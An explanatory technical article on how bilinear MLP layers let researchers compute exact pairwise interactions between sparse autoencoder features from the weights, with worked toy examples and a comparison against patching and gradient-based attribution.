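# Measuring interactions between sparse autoencoder features through bilinear weights

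## Bilinear layers, sparse autoencoders and the question of how features combine

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network computes its outputs, using the network's internal numbers as well as its behaviour. Much recent work in the field relies on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small auxiliary networks that describe a language model's internal state as a short list of active "features". Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a grammatical role. An SAE identifies the features present at one point in the model, but not how the model computed them from the features one layer earlier. In most language models, that computation has no simple description in terms of pairs of features. It does have one in a *bilinear layer*, where every output is a weighted sum of products of two inputs. Anyone who has the trained weights can calculate the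 coefficients of that sum without running the model on any text.

### MLP layers and the trouble with ReLU

Almost all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector of numbers for each token. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, because each layer adds its output to the vector and leaves the rest in place. Two types of layer alternate. Attention layers carry information from one token's vector to another's, while MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) work on each token's vector separately. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, MLP layers mainly transform features and generate new ones. In the original design an MLP layer computes

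W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the token's vector, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of trained weights, and b₁ and b₂ are trained constants. W₁ maps x to a longer vector, whose entries are the layer's hidden units or neurons. The activation function σ then acts on each hidden unit separately, and W₂ maps the result back to the original length.

Without σ, the layer would be a single linear map, and the effect of two inputs together would equal the sum of their separate effects. Any interaction between features in the layer therefore comes from σ. The original transformer used ReLU for σ, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

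A made-up hidden unit shows why this is hard to analyse. Suppose feature A adds 2 to the unit's input, feature B subtracts 3, and feature C adds 4. The unit outputs 2 with A alone, 0 with B alone, and 0 with both. The output for both is 2 less than the sum of their separate outputs, so one might record an interaction of −2 between A and B. With C also active, the unit outputs 4 for C alone, 6 for A and C, 1 for B and C, and 3 for all three. Adding A now raises the output by 2 whether or not B is present, so the interaction between A and B is zero. The interaction therefore depends on whether C is active. A real layer sums thousands of such units, each with its own threshold, so the joint effect of two features can depend on everything else in the input.

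### The bilinear layer

A bilinear layer gets its nonlinearity from multiplication. It computes

P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

where W and V are two matrices that each map the same input x to a vector of hidden units, ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and P maps the products to the output. There is no activation function.

The design is many years older than its use in interpretability. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, traces it through a 2016 paper by Dauphin and colleagues to work by Mnih and Hinton in 2007. The bilinear layer is a type of gated linear unit, which multiplies the outputs of two linear maps, usually after passing one of them through an activation function. SwiGLU, which uses a smooth activation function called Swish, is the MLP layer in models such as Llama 3, and removing the Swish leaves a bilinear layer. In Shazeer's comparison at equal size and computation,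 the bilinear layer reached a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 1.648, against 1.677 for ReLU and 1.636 for SwiGLU. Logan Riggs, in *tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, later found bilinear and SwiGLU layers "basically the same" in models of about 500 million parameters.

The formula for a single output takes a few lines to derive. Let w_a and v_a be row a of W and of V. Hidden unit a then has the value

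(w_a·x)(v_a·x) = xᵀ(w_a v_aᵀ)x

where w_a v_aᵀ is the square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is w_ai v_aj. Next, pick a direction u in the output space. It could be one coordinate of the output or any mixture of coordinates. The output along u is a weighted sum of the hidden units, and the weight on unit a is c_a = Σ_k u_k p_ka, where the p_ka are the entries of P. Collecting the matrices gives

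output along u = Σ_a c_a xᵀ(w_a v_aᵀ)x = xᵀQx, with Q = Σ_a c_a w_a v_aᵀ.

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) call Q the *interaction matrix* for u. The output xᵀQx is the sum of q_ij x_i x_j over all pairs i and j, so each entry of Q is the coefficient on one product of two inputs. Stacking the interaction matrices for all output coordinates gives a three-way array, the *bilinear tensor*, with entries b_kij = Σ_a p_ka w_ai v_aj. The tensor fully describes the layer's computation, but it is large. A layer with 512 inputs, 2,048 hidden units and 512 outputs has about 3 million weights, and its tensor has 134 million entries. Working with one interaction matrix at a time avoids storing the full tensor.

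Q as derived contains some redundancy. Take a single hidden unit with two inputs, w = (1, 2) and v = (3, −1). Its value is

(x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂².

The matrix w vᵀ has rows (3, −1) and (6, −2). Its two off-diagonal entries, −1 and 6, both multiply x₁x₂, so only their sum, 5, affects the output. Replacing each with their average, 2.5, gives a matrix with rows (3, 2.5) and (2.5, −2) that computes the same function.

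In general, any square matrix Q is the sum of a symmetric part ½(Q + Qᵀ), which equals its own transpose, and an antisymmetric part A = ½(Q − Qᵀ), for which Aᵀ = −A. Since xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx, which is −xᵀAx, so it must be zero. The antisymmetric part therefore contributes nothing to xᵀQx for any input x, and from here on Q means the symmetric part. The product x₁x₂ appears twice in the expanded sum, with coefficients q₁₂ and q₂₁, so its total coefficient is twice the matrix entry.

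Because every term is a product of two inputs, doubling x quadruples the output, and replacing x with −x changes nothing. A feature that appears alone can act only through its own square. Pearce and colleagues report that this restriction caused no trouble on real tasks, and most of their models have no bias terms. If a layer does have biases, the same algebra works after appending a constant 1 to x and adding the biases as an extra column to each of W and V. Products with the constant then give the missing linear terms, and the constant times itself gives a fixed offset.

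Much of the later analysis uses the eigenvectors of the symmetric matrix Q. An *eigenvector* of Q is a direction v that Q only rescales, so that Qv = λv, and the number λ is its *eigenvalue*. By the spectral theorem, a symmetric matrix with d rows has d eigenvectors of length one, all at right angles to each other, with real eigenvalues. Using these eigenvectors as axes removes the cross terms, so xᵀQx is the sum of λ_i(v_i·x)². The small example above has eigenvalues of about 4.04 and −3.04, and its output is 4.04(0.92x₁ + 0.38x₂)² − 3.04(−0.38x₁ + 0.92x₂)². The *rank* of a symmetric matrix is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. If a few eigenvalues are much larger in absolute value than the rest, keeping only those terms gives a low-rank approximation, and no other matrix of the same rank is closer to Q.

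The architecture does not make a low rank likely. Each hidden unit contributes at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue, as in the example, but 2,048 units acting on 512 inputs can together produce a matrix with 512 nonzero eigenvalues. If a trained model's interaction matrices have only a few large eigenvalues, that is a result of training.

### Sparse autoencoders

An interaction matrix over the raw entries of x is exact but nearly impossible to interpret, because individual entries rarely mean anything. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation in the residual stream singles out its coordinate axes, so a meaningful direction can lie at any angle to them. Even single neurons inside MLP layers often respond to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore work with the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions, and that a model's internal vector is roughly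 a sum of these directions, each multiplied by a strength. The evidence is decent but mixed, since single directions can steer models in predictable ways, but some documented representations can't be captured by any single direction.

A further difficulty is that a space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more features than that, their directions must overlap, which is known as superposition. A dictionary with one entry per dimension of the layer then has too few entries to give each feature its own (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). Overlap does little damage as long as few features are active together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this sparsity as a hope, which seems accurate.

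An SAE searches for such a dictionary by learning to rebuild the model's vectors from a few pieces. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use the form

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b.

Each row of the encoder W_enc is one feature's *encoder direction*, and its product with the centred input x − b gives that feature's raw score. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero, giving the feature activations z. Each column of the decoder W_dec is one feature's *decoder direction*, and the decoder rebuilds the input as a sum of the active features' columns, weighted by their activations. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction. Earlier SAEs used a ReLU instead of TopK and added a penalty on the total activation to keep z sparse. Gao and colleagues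 prefer TopK partly because that penalty shrinks all the activations towards zero, and partly because TopK fixes the number of active features directly. Pearce and colleagues used TopK with k = 30 and, for their smallest language model, a dictionary four times as wide as the layer, with 2,048 features for 512 dimensions.

Low reconstruction error does not prove that the features are the ones the model uses. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per input could reconstruct every possible vector perfectly by having an entry for each, but it would not help explain the model. Real dictionaries also miss part of the signal. When Gao and colleagues replaced an internal vector of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature SAE, the model's prediction loss rose to what they would expect from a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.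 Any description of a model in terms of SAE features has this kind of error.

The larger obstacle to studying how features combine is that SAEs do not model the layers between them. Suppose an SAE trained on the input of an MLP layer has one feature for the word "bank" and another for text about rivers, and a second SAE, trained on the layer's output, has a feature for river banks. The layer may build the output feature from the conjunction of the two input features, but neither SAE can confirm this. Each models the vector at its own location as a plain sum of features, with no term for what the layer does with a pair. *PolySAE* (2026) notes that standard SAE designs share this assumption of a plain sum. Researchers usually label features by looking at the texts that activate them, but Liu and Deng (2026) object in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that this practice overlooks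 a feature's computational role. Researchers can estimate that role from gradients, or by changing an internal activation and measuring the downstream effects, but these estimates depend on the inputs they choose.

### Where the idea came from

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) analysed small transformers by expanding them into sums of terms that can be interpreted separately. It left out MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard model's parameters, because their activation functions blocked the expansion. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed bilinear layers to avoid this problem and wrote out the expansion for a one-layer transformer with a bilinear layer.

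The part of the note that matters most here concerns features. Assume the input is a sum of feature directions, x = Σ_i a_i d_i, where a_i is the activation of feature i and d_i its direction. Substituting this into the bilinear layer and multiplying out gives

output along u = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (d_iᵀQd_j).

The bracket contains only weights and feature directions, so, unlike in the ReLU example, it is the same for every input and no third feature can alter it. Sharkey calls such layers "additively pairwise nonlinear", placing them between linear layers, where features do not interact, and standard MLPs, where the effect of one feature can depend on all the others at once. A real SAE reconstructs x with some error, so the formula gives the layer's exact response to the reconstruction but only approximates its response to x.

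Sharkey compares ReLU and bilinear layers by writing each as a linear map multiplied elementwise by a "modifier" vector. For ReLU, the modifier is a vector of ones and zeros that records which units are on. The only general way to find it is to run the layer, so it does not help explain what the layer does. For a bilinear layer, the modifier is Wx, a linear function of the input.

The motive was partly that networks may be able to represent exponentially many features, which would make listing them all hopeless. It might still be feasible to understand the smaller set of rules that construct them, much as one can understand a program without listing all its possible runs. Sharkey labelled this part of the note speculative and reported no experiments. Sharkey suggested starting with the largest coefficients or with standard decompositions of the tensor, but left open whether either would produce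 anything interpretable.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) ran the first tests in *Weight-based Decomposition*, a project that began at the AI Safety Camp research programme, and added the symmetry argument and the eigenvectors. In a classifier of handwritten digits, keeping ten eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and many of the leading eigenvectors looked like digits or strokes when plotted. Their language results were more preliminary. In a one-layer model trained on simple children's stories, the strongest positive eigenvector for the output "swim" responded both to phrases like "love to" and to putting on clothes (as in "swimsuit"), so a single eigenvector could mix several meanings. They did not use SAEs in this first version. They considered their method's independence from any dataset an advantage over SAEs, but suggested that the two methods might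 work well together.

Pearce and colleagues, now including Sharkey, combined bilinear layers with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in a follow-up published at ICLR in 2025. They trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of MLP layers in bilinear language models, and used the SAEs' feature directions to rewrite the bilinear tensor so that its entries refer to features instead of raw coordinates.

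## Turning the weights into a table of feature interactions

Rewriting the bilinear tensor in terms of features requires one dictionary for the vectors that enter the layer and another for the vectors that leave it. Each SAE feature has an encoder direction and a decoder direction, and the method uses the decoder directions of the input features and the encoder directions of the output features. The algebra is short enough to check by hand on a layer with two inputs.

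### From directions to pairs of features

The input SAE rebuilds x as a sum of its active features, x = Σ_i z_i d_i, where z_i is the activation of input feature i and d_i is its decoder direction. (The SAE's constant offset comes back below, together with the biases.) Pick an output direction u with interaction matrix Q, and suppose only two features are active. Then

xᵀQx = (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂)ᵀQ(z₁d₁ + z₂d₂) = z₁²(d₁ᵀQd₁) + z₂²(d₂ᵀQd₂) + 2z₁z₂(d₁ᵀQd₂).

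Multiplying out produces two cross terms, d₁ᵀQd₂ and d₂ᵀQd₁, which are equal because Q is symmetric. Including more features only adds more terms that pair a feature with itself or with another feature. This is Sharkey's expansion, except that the directions come from a trained SAE, whereas Sharkey had to assume them.

The table's entries are t_ij = d_iᵀQd_j. The entries t_ii are self-interactions, and the rest are cross-interactions. As with the raw entries of Q, the full coefficient on z₁z₂ is 2t₁₂. An undated note, *Computing ANDs in bilinear layers*, avoids the factor of two by merging both orders of a pair into one term. Either convention works, but comparing the sizes of self- and cross-interactions requires knowing which one is in use.

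A dictionary of 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries for each output direction. On any one token, most of these entries have no effect because at least one of their two features is inactive. With 30 active features, the output along u depends on 30 self-interactions and 435 distinct cross-interactions, or 465 entries in total.

The size of an entry also depends on the length of the decoder directions. If d_i were twice as long, z_i would be half as large, and the self-interaction t_ii would quadruple without any change in the layer's behaviour. Pearce and colleagues normalised their decoder directions, which removes this dependence. Each entry is still a coefficient that is multiplied by both features' activations, so a small entry between two features that usually have activations of 10 can matter more than a large entry between two that rarely exceed 0.5.

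### Encoder directions on the output side

To get a matrix for an output feature, one has to choose a direction u. The encoder direction is the better choice because the aim is to explain why the feature is active, and the encoder determines that, as *Llama Scope* (2024) also notes. The decoder direction instead describes what the feature adds to the reconstruction.

The choice between encoder and decoder directions matters when features overlap. Suppose two output features, A and B, have decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If the layer outputs (0.6, 0.8), then B is active with strength 1 and A should be inactive, but the dot product of the output with A's decoder direction is 0.6. A table built from decoder directions would therefore show a pair of input features driving A when the pair drove only B. An encoder direction of (1, −0.75) for A avoids this mistake, because it gives 0.6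 − 0.6 = 0 on this output and still gives 1 on (1, 0).

Trained SAEs seem to make such adjustments. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), as quoted by a commenter in a discussion of *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, found that similar features have encoder weights offset from their decoder weights in a way that prevents crosstalk. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also reports that features with closer nearest neighbours tend to have less similar encoder and decoder directions. A feature at right angles to all others would ideally have the same encoder and decoder direction. More generally, *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) states that feature A's effect on feature B's score depends on the dot product of A's decoder direction with B's encoder direction. This quantity can change when A and B are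 swapped, unlike the overlap between their decoder directions.

Pearce and colleagues initialized each encoder direction to equal the matching decoder direction, then let the two diverge during training. They give a general formula for any pair of dictionaries and a variant for SAEs that uses encoder directions. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a later survey (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026), repeats only the general formula, so a reader who starts there could easily pick the wrong direction.

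Let e_o be the encoder direction of output feature o, and let b_out be the output SAE's offset. Setting u = e_o gives one interaction matrix per output feature, and stacking them gives the complete table:

t_oij = Σ_k Σ_m Σ_n e_ok b_kmn d_im d_jn

score of o = Σ_i Σ_j t_oij z_i z_j − e_o·b_out

activation of o = its score if that is among the 30 largest, otherwise 0.

Here k runs over the layer's output coordinates, m and n run over its input coordinates, and b_kmn is the bilinear tensor. The version that Pearce and colleagues printed differs in three places. It omits the output SAE's offset. They define the table with the output feature in the first index, but their next equation sums over the first two indices and treats the last as the output. This mismatch matters because the table is symmetric only in the two input features. They also wrote a ReLU where their SAEs used TopK.

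With a ReLU, a feature's activation depends only on its own score, but with TopK it also depends on the other features' scores. For example, a score of 6 becomes an activation of 0 if 30 other features score higher. The table therefore determines every score, but finding a TopK activation requires all the scores. If a feature is among the top k, ReLU and TopK almost always give it the same activation. Gao and colleagues apply a ReLU after TopK in their code and found no visible difference in training, because the largest scores are nearly always positive. All of this holds exactly only for the SAE's reconstruction of x.

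### A layer small enough to work by hand

Take a layer with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. W and V are the same matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the output weights are 1/4 and −1/4. The output is

¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)² = x₁x₂.

The interaction matrix Q is ¼ times the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), minus ¼ times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The diagonal entries cancel and each off-diagonal entry is ¼ + ¼ = 1/2, so Q has rows (0, 1/2) and (1/2, 0).

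Suppose the input dictionary has three features: "not" with decoder direction (1, 0), "bad" with (0, 1), and "good" with (0, −1). "Good" and "bad" point in opposite directions, but they need separate entries because SAE activations are practically never negative. Let the layer's single output be the score of an output feature for the phrase "not bad". Multiplying Q by each pair of decoder directions gives the table.

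| | not | bad | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **not** | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| **bad** | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| **good** | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |

If "not" has activation 2 and "bad" has activation 3, the score is 2 × ½ × 2 × 3 = 6, which equals x₁x₂ for the input (2, 3). If either feature is inactive, the score is 0. Replacing "bad" with "good" at the same activation gives −6.

*Computing ANDs in bilinear layers* explains that multiplying two feature activations computes an AND if each is either 0 or 1, since the product is 1 exactly when both features are present. The match is looser for graded activations. Activations of 0.1 and 10 have the same product as 1 and 1, although most people would hesitate to say that a feature at 0.1 is present.

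Looking at the hidden units one at a time would not reveal the AND. The next table lists each unit's value before the output weights are applied, with every active feature at strength 1.

| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bad | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| not, bad | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| not, good | 0 | 4 | −1 |

Units 1 and 2 each respond to "not" alone and to "bad" alone. Unit 2's first three rows match XOR, which is true when exactly one of two things is present, rather than AND. Someone who labelled the units by the inputs that activate them might call both "negation or negative sentiment" and miss that the layer computes an AND, which appears only once the output weights subtract one unit from the other. In a trained layer, hundreds of units might contribute to such a computation, and the interaction matrix adds up their contributions in the same way.

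### The eigenvalues of an AND

The matrix with rows (0, 1/2) and (1/2, 0) has eigenvalues +1/2 and −1/2. The corresponding unit eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which point towards "not" plus "bad" and "not" minus "bad". An input with only "not" has the same dot product with both, so the squared dot products cancel when multiplied by their eigenvalues and added. Adding an equal amount of "bad" raises the dot product with the first eigenvector and reduces the other to zero, leaving only the positive term.

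The same pair appears for any AND between two orthogonal directions. Let p and q be such directions, each of length one, and let c be their interaction. An output that contains only their product is 2c(p·x)(q·x), and its matrix is

Q = c(pqᵀ + qpᵀ).

Since p·p = q·q = 1 and p·q = 0, applying Q to p + q gives c(p + q), and applying it to p − q gives −c(p − q). Q maps any vector perpendicular to both p and q to zero. Its eigenvalues are therefore c, −c and, for all the remaining directions, 0.

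It also works in reverse. If a matrix has just two nonzero eigenvalues, λ and −λ, with eigenvectors v₁ and v₂, the output is

λ(v₁·x)² − λ(v₂·x)² = λ((v₁ + v₂)·x)((v₁ − v₂)·x),

which is a product of two orthogonal directions. A large positive eigenvalue beside a negative one of similar size is thus a good reason to look for an AND, even before bringing in a dictionary of input features. Pearce and colleagues found eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66 for one output feature of a trained language model. But nothing in the algebra guarantees that the two directions in the product correspond to SAE features, or to anything a person could name.

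A single eigenvector can't produce an AND. Its contribution is a squared dot product, which is large when the input points strongly along or against the eigenvector, and small when the input contains equal amounts of both directions. This XOR-like behaviour, which Pearce and colleagues noted in their earliest digit classifiers, means that an approximation with one eigenvector per output feature can't represent even the toy layer above.

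If p and q overlap, with p·q = s, the same calculation gives eigenvalues c(1 + s) and −c(1 − s). At s = 0.8 and c = 1/2 they are 0.9 and −0.1. The positive term is then much larger, and the "AND" is close to the square of the input's component along one shared direction, because two nearly parallel features are hard to activate separately.

These are eigenvalues of Q, the matrix over the layer's raw inputs, not of the feature table. The three-feature table above has eigenvalues of about 0.71, −0.71 and 0. The nonzero ones are larger than 1/2 in magnitude because "bad" and "good" lie on the same line, so the table includes that line twice. Adding near-duplicate features to a dictionary would inflate the table's eigenvalues further without changing those of Q.

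### What happens when features overlap

So far the features have been either orthogonal or exact opposites, whereas most directions in a real dictionary overlap a little. Add a fourth feature with decoder direction (0.6, 0.8), which also has length one. Multiplying it by Q gives (0.4, 0.3), and the new entries follow:

- with "not": 0.4
- with "bad": 0.3
- with itself: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.48

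The new feature's interaction with "good" is −0.3. The layer still computes only x₁x₂, but the new feature interacts with every feature in the dictionary and can produce an output on its own, because its direction is partly "not" and partly "bad".

What the feature represents determines whether those numbers are informative. A self-interaction of 0.48 is reasonable if the feature stands for the word "harmless", which combines a negation with something negative. The same 0.48 is interference if the feature stands for Tuesdays and has this direction only because the model lacked room. The weights and directions are identical in both cases, so the table can't distinguish them. Telling them apart would require looking at the texts that activate the feature, or checking whether the supposed interaction matters to the model's output.

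Overlap also makes the division into pairs ambiguous. The input (0.6, 0.8) could be "not" at 0.6 together with "bad" at 0.8, in which case the table attributes the output to their cross-interaction, 2 × ½ × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. It could also be the new feature at strength 1, in which case the same 0.48 comes from a self-interaction. The SAE's training determines which description applies, so an exact expansion can still give a poor explanation if the dictionary is poorly chosen.

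### Computing an entry from W, V and P

The complete table is far too large to be worth storing, at 8.6 billion entries for 2,048 input and 2,048 output features. Fortunately any entry follows directly from the layer's three weight matrices. Substituting the formula for Q into d_iᵀQd_j gives

t_oij = ½ Σ_a c_a [(w_a·d_i)(v_a·d_j) + (w_a·d_j)(v_a·d_i)],

where a runs over the hidden units, w_a and v_a are rows of W and V, and c_a is the dot product of the encoder direction e_o with column a of P. In words: send one decoder direction through W and the other through V, multiply the results entry by entry, do the same with the two directions exchanged, and average. Then sum over the hidden units, weighting each by its effect on the output feature.

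In the toy layer, W and V are equal, so swapping the two directions doesn't change the result. Both matrices map "not" to (1, 1) and the overlapping feature to (1.4, −0.2). The entrywise product of these vectors is (1.4, −0.2), and applying the output weights gives 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.4, as before.

Computing many entries is faster if the products they share, WD, VD and EP, are computed only once. Here the columns of D are the decoder directions and the rows of E are the encoder directions. In the small language model of Pearce and colleagues, which has 2,048 hidden units, each product has about 4.2 million numbers, and each entry of the table is then a sum of 2,048 terms. To study a single output feature, it is simpler to form its 512 × 512 matrix Q and compute DᵀQD, which contains all its interactions. The product DᵀQd_i is enough to find the partners of one input feature i.

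This works because the weights already hold the tensor in factored form. Sharkey wrote the tensor as W and V joined through a three-way array that has ones where all three indices are equal and zeros elsewhere, so each hidden unit contributes one product and no products cross between units. A sum of this type is called a canonical polyadic (CP) form. Tarasov and colleagues point out that finding the shortest CP form of an arbitrary tensor is NP-hard. Here, training supplies a usable CP form, though not necessarily the shortest.

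The saving grows with the width of the model. Tarasov and colleagues use the dimensions of Llama 3 8B as an example, which has 4,096 inputs and 14,336 hidden units per layer. A bilinear layer of that size would have about 176 million weights, while its tensor over raw coordinates would have 69 billion entries. The example illustrates only the sizes, because Llama's actual layers contain an activation function and so are not bilinear.

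The factored form also gives a vector in the layer's output space for each pair of input features, if we leave out the encoder direction and stop after P. *Computing ANDs in bilinear layers* treats each of these vectors as an output feature. When several pairs have nearly the same vector, the layer computes a sum such as z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ + z₅z₆ and represents it along one direction. An output feature for "not bad" could be such a sum, with "never" and "awful" contributing alongside "not" and "bad". Its interaction matrix would then have several large entries and, if the directions involved were all orthogonal, a pair of opposite eigenvalues for every AND.

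### Biases and offsets

Biases let a feature act in proportion to its own strength. If hidden unit a adds a constant β_a to its first factor and γ_a to its second, its value is

(w_a·x + β_a)(v_a·x + γ_a) = (w_a·x)(v_a·x) + γ_a(w_a·x) + β_a(v_a·x) + β_aγ_a.

Pearce and colleagues call the three kinds of term "interaction", "linear" and "constant". In an ordinary MLP layer a bias only shifts a unit's input by a fixed amount, whereas here each bias also multiplies the other factor and so gives single features an effect of their own. For an output feature o, the linear coefficient of input feature i is

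Σ_a c_a [γ_a(w_a·d_i) + β_a(v_a·d_i)],

and the constant is Σ_a c_a β_a γ_a.

In the toy layer, add 2 to both factors of the first hidden unit and leave the second alone. The output becomes

¼(x₁ + x₂ + 2)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)² = (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) = x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂ + 1.

The interaction between "not" and "bad" is still 1/2. Both features now also have a linear coefficient of 1, "good" has a coefficient of −1, and the output is 1 when no feature is active. The output is 2 when only "not" is active at strength 1, and 4 when "not" and "bad" are both active at strength 1.

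Appending a constant 1 to x puts all of this into the same table, with the constant as an extra feature that is active on every token with strength 1. Its cross-interactions are half the linear coefficients, and its self-interaction is the constant term. (The recipe as Pearce and colleagues print it appends V's bias to both weight matrices; W should get its own.)

The input SAE's offset has a similar effect, even in a layer without biases. With an offset b_in, the reconstruction is b_in + Σ_i z_i d_i, and multiplying out also gives a linear term 2(b_inᵀQd_i)z_i for each feature and a constant b_inᵀQb_in. If the toy layer had no biases but its SAE had an offset of (0.5, 0), the score would be z_not z_bad + 0.5 z_bad, ignoring "good". "Bad" would then raise the score by itself because the average input already contained some "not". The published formula also omits these terms, so its scores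 are correct only when neither SAE's offset contributes.

Pearce and colleagues write that adding biases lets a bilinear layer approximate every two-input logic gate well. For example, OR is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ when the inputs are 0 or 1. But they found that trained layers often used squares where a constant from the biases would have been simpler.

Their clearest exception was an image classifier trained to output "True" if a picture closely resembled one particular handwritten 1 or its negative, and "False" otherwise. A single eigenvector can make this comparison, because the square of its dot product with the image is large for both the target and its negative. But the classifier also needs a threshold for how close the match must be. When the model had biases, it learned a negative contribution that served as this threshold. A model without biases relied instead on quadratic patterns in the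 training images that did not generalize to new ones.

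## Exact interactions compared with patching and gradient estimates

Patching is the usual way to find out what one part of a network contributes to another. Researchers change or remove an internal activation, rerun the rest of the network, and measure how some later quantity changes. Each change needs its own run, so they often use gradients instead, which give that quantity's local rate of change with respect to all activations at once. Both approaches work in any network. In a bilinear layer, the weights give the exact interactions, so we can check both kinds of estimate against them.

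### Measures for single features

In the layer from the previous section, if "not" has activation 2 and "bad" has activation 3, the score is 6. Removing either feature lowers the score by 6, to 0. The two effects sum to 12, twice the score, because each removal sets the same product to zero.

In general, write the score as f(z) = Σ_i Σ_j t_ij z_i z_j, ignoring biases and offsets for now. Setting z_i to zero deletes every term that contains it, so the score falls by

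t_ii z_i² + 2 Σ_{j≠i} t_ij z_i z_j.

Summing this over all features counts each self-interaction once and each cross-interaction twice.

The gradient of the score with respect to z_i is 2 Σ_j t_ij z_j, which is 3 for "not" and 2 for "bad". Multiplying by the activations gives 6 and 6 again. For any quadratic, these products sum to twice the output. Gradient times activation differs from removal only because it counts a feature's self-interaction twice. For example, the overlapping feature in the previous section had a self-interaction of 0.48. If it is the only active feature and has strength 1, removing it lowers the score by 0.48, but gradient times activation gives 0.96.

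Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), correct the total. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from a chosen baseline to the actual input, then multiplies by how far each input moved. The results always add up to the change in output, a property called completeness. Along a line from zero, the gradient of a quadratic grows in proportion to the distance covered, so its average is half its final value. Feature i therefore receives

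t_ii z_i² + Σ_{j≠i} t_ij z_i z_j,

which splits every cross-interaction evenly between its two features. In the example each feature gets 3.

The even split depends on the baseline. If the line starts with both features at 1 instead of 0, the output rises by 5, with 2 attributed to "not" and 3 to "bad". Zero is a natural baseline for SAE features because most are inactive on any given token, but other baselines are possible.

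We cannot tell from any of these numbers which features work together. The sum 1.5z_not + z_bad also equals 6 at these activations, and integrated gradients from zero again give 3 and 3, although the formula contains no interaction. Interactions can also cancel. If a feature has a strong positive interaction with one active partner, an equally strong negative interaction with another, and no other interactions, all three measures give it zero.

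### The double difference

To isolate a pair, one has to remove each feature separately and then both together. The *double difference* is

f(both present) − f(without i) − f(without j) + f(without either) = 2 t_ij z_i z_j.

A term that involves neither feature appears in all four runs, twice with each sign, so it cancels. A term that involves i but not j appears only in the two runs that keep i, once with each sign, so it also cancels. Only the product of the two features remains. For "not" and "bad", the result is 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6, and dividing by 2 × 2 × 3 gives 1/2, which matches the table entry.

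| Measure | General formula on a quadratic | "Not" at 2, "bad" at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing feature i | t_ii z_i² + 2 Σ_{j≠i} t_ij z_i z_j | 6 each, total 12 |
| Gradient times activation | 2t_ii z_i² + 2 Σ_{j≠i} t_ij z_i z_j | 6 each, total 12 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | t_ii z_i² + Σ_{j≠i} t_ij z_i z_j | 3 each, total 6 |
| Double difference for i and j | 2t_ij z_i z_j | 6 for the pair |

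The cancellation also removes biases, offsets and every interaction with a third feature. The SAE's reconstruction error cancels too, if it is the same in all four runs. Patching doesn't need any text either, because 2t_ij can be computed from the layer's outputs on d_i + d_j, d_i, d_j and zero. So for a bilinear layer, careful pairwise patching can find anything that can be found from the weights.

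Computing interactions from the weights is faster than patching and covers more pairs. With 30 active features, patching every pair on one token takes 466 runs of the layer: one with nothing removed, 30 with one feature removed and 435 with two removed. Those runs don't measure interactions between features that were not active together. Multiplying out DᵀQD gives all 2.1 million entries for one output feature at once, without a baseline or any text. The features still come from SAEs trained on a dataset, a limitation Pearce and colleagues acknowledge.

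An ordinary MLP, by contrast, has no fixed interaction value to recover. In the earlier example of a single ReLU unit, the double difference for A and B was −2 without C, −1 with C at half strength, and 0 with C at full strength. The double difference is also not proportional to the activations. Doubling A without C changes it from −2 to −3, whereas a bilinear layer would give −4.

Second derivatives can also measure pairwise interactions. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) extends integrated gradients to pairwise interactions in networks of any architecture. For a bilinear layer, the second derivative with respect to z_i and z_j is 2t_ij for every input. For a ReLU layer, it is zero wherever it exists because the layer is linear between its thresholds, so interactions appear only when a change crosses a threshold.

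Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested how well pairwise interactions between SAE features account for the behaviour of ordinary language models. On each prompt, they removed random subsets of the 16 most active features, kept the rest of the activation fixed, including the SAE's error, and recorded the effect on a behaviour such as subject-verb agreement. For each prompt, they then fitted two formulas to 256 subsets, one that adds up the features' separate effects and one that also has a term for every pair, and tested both on 128 other subsets.

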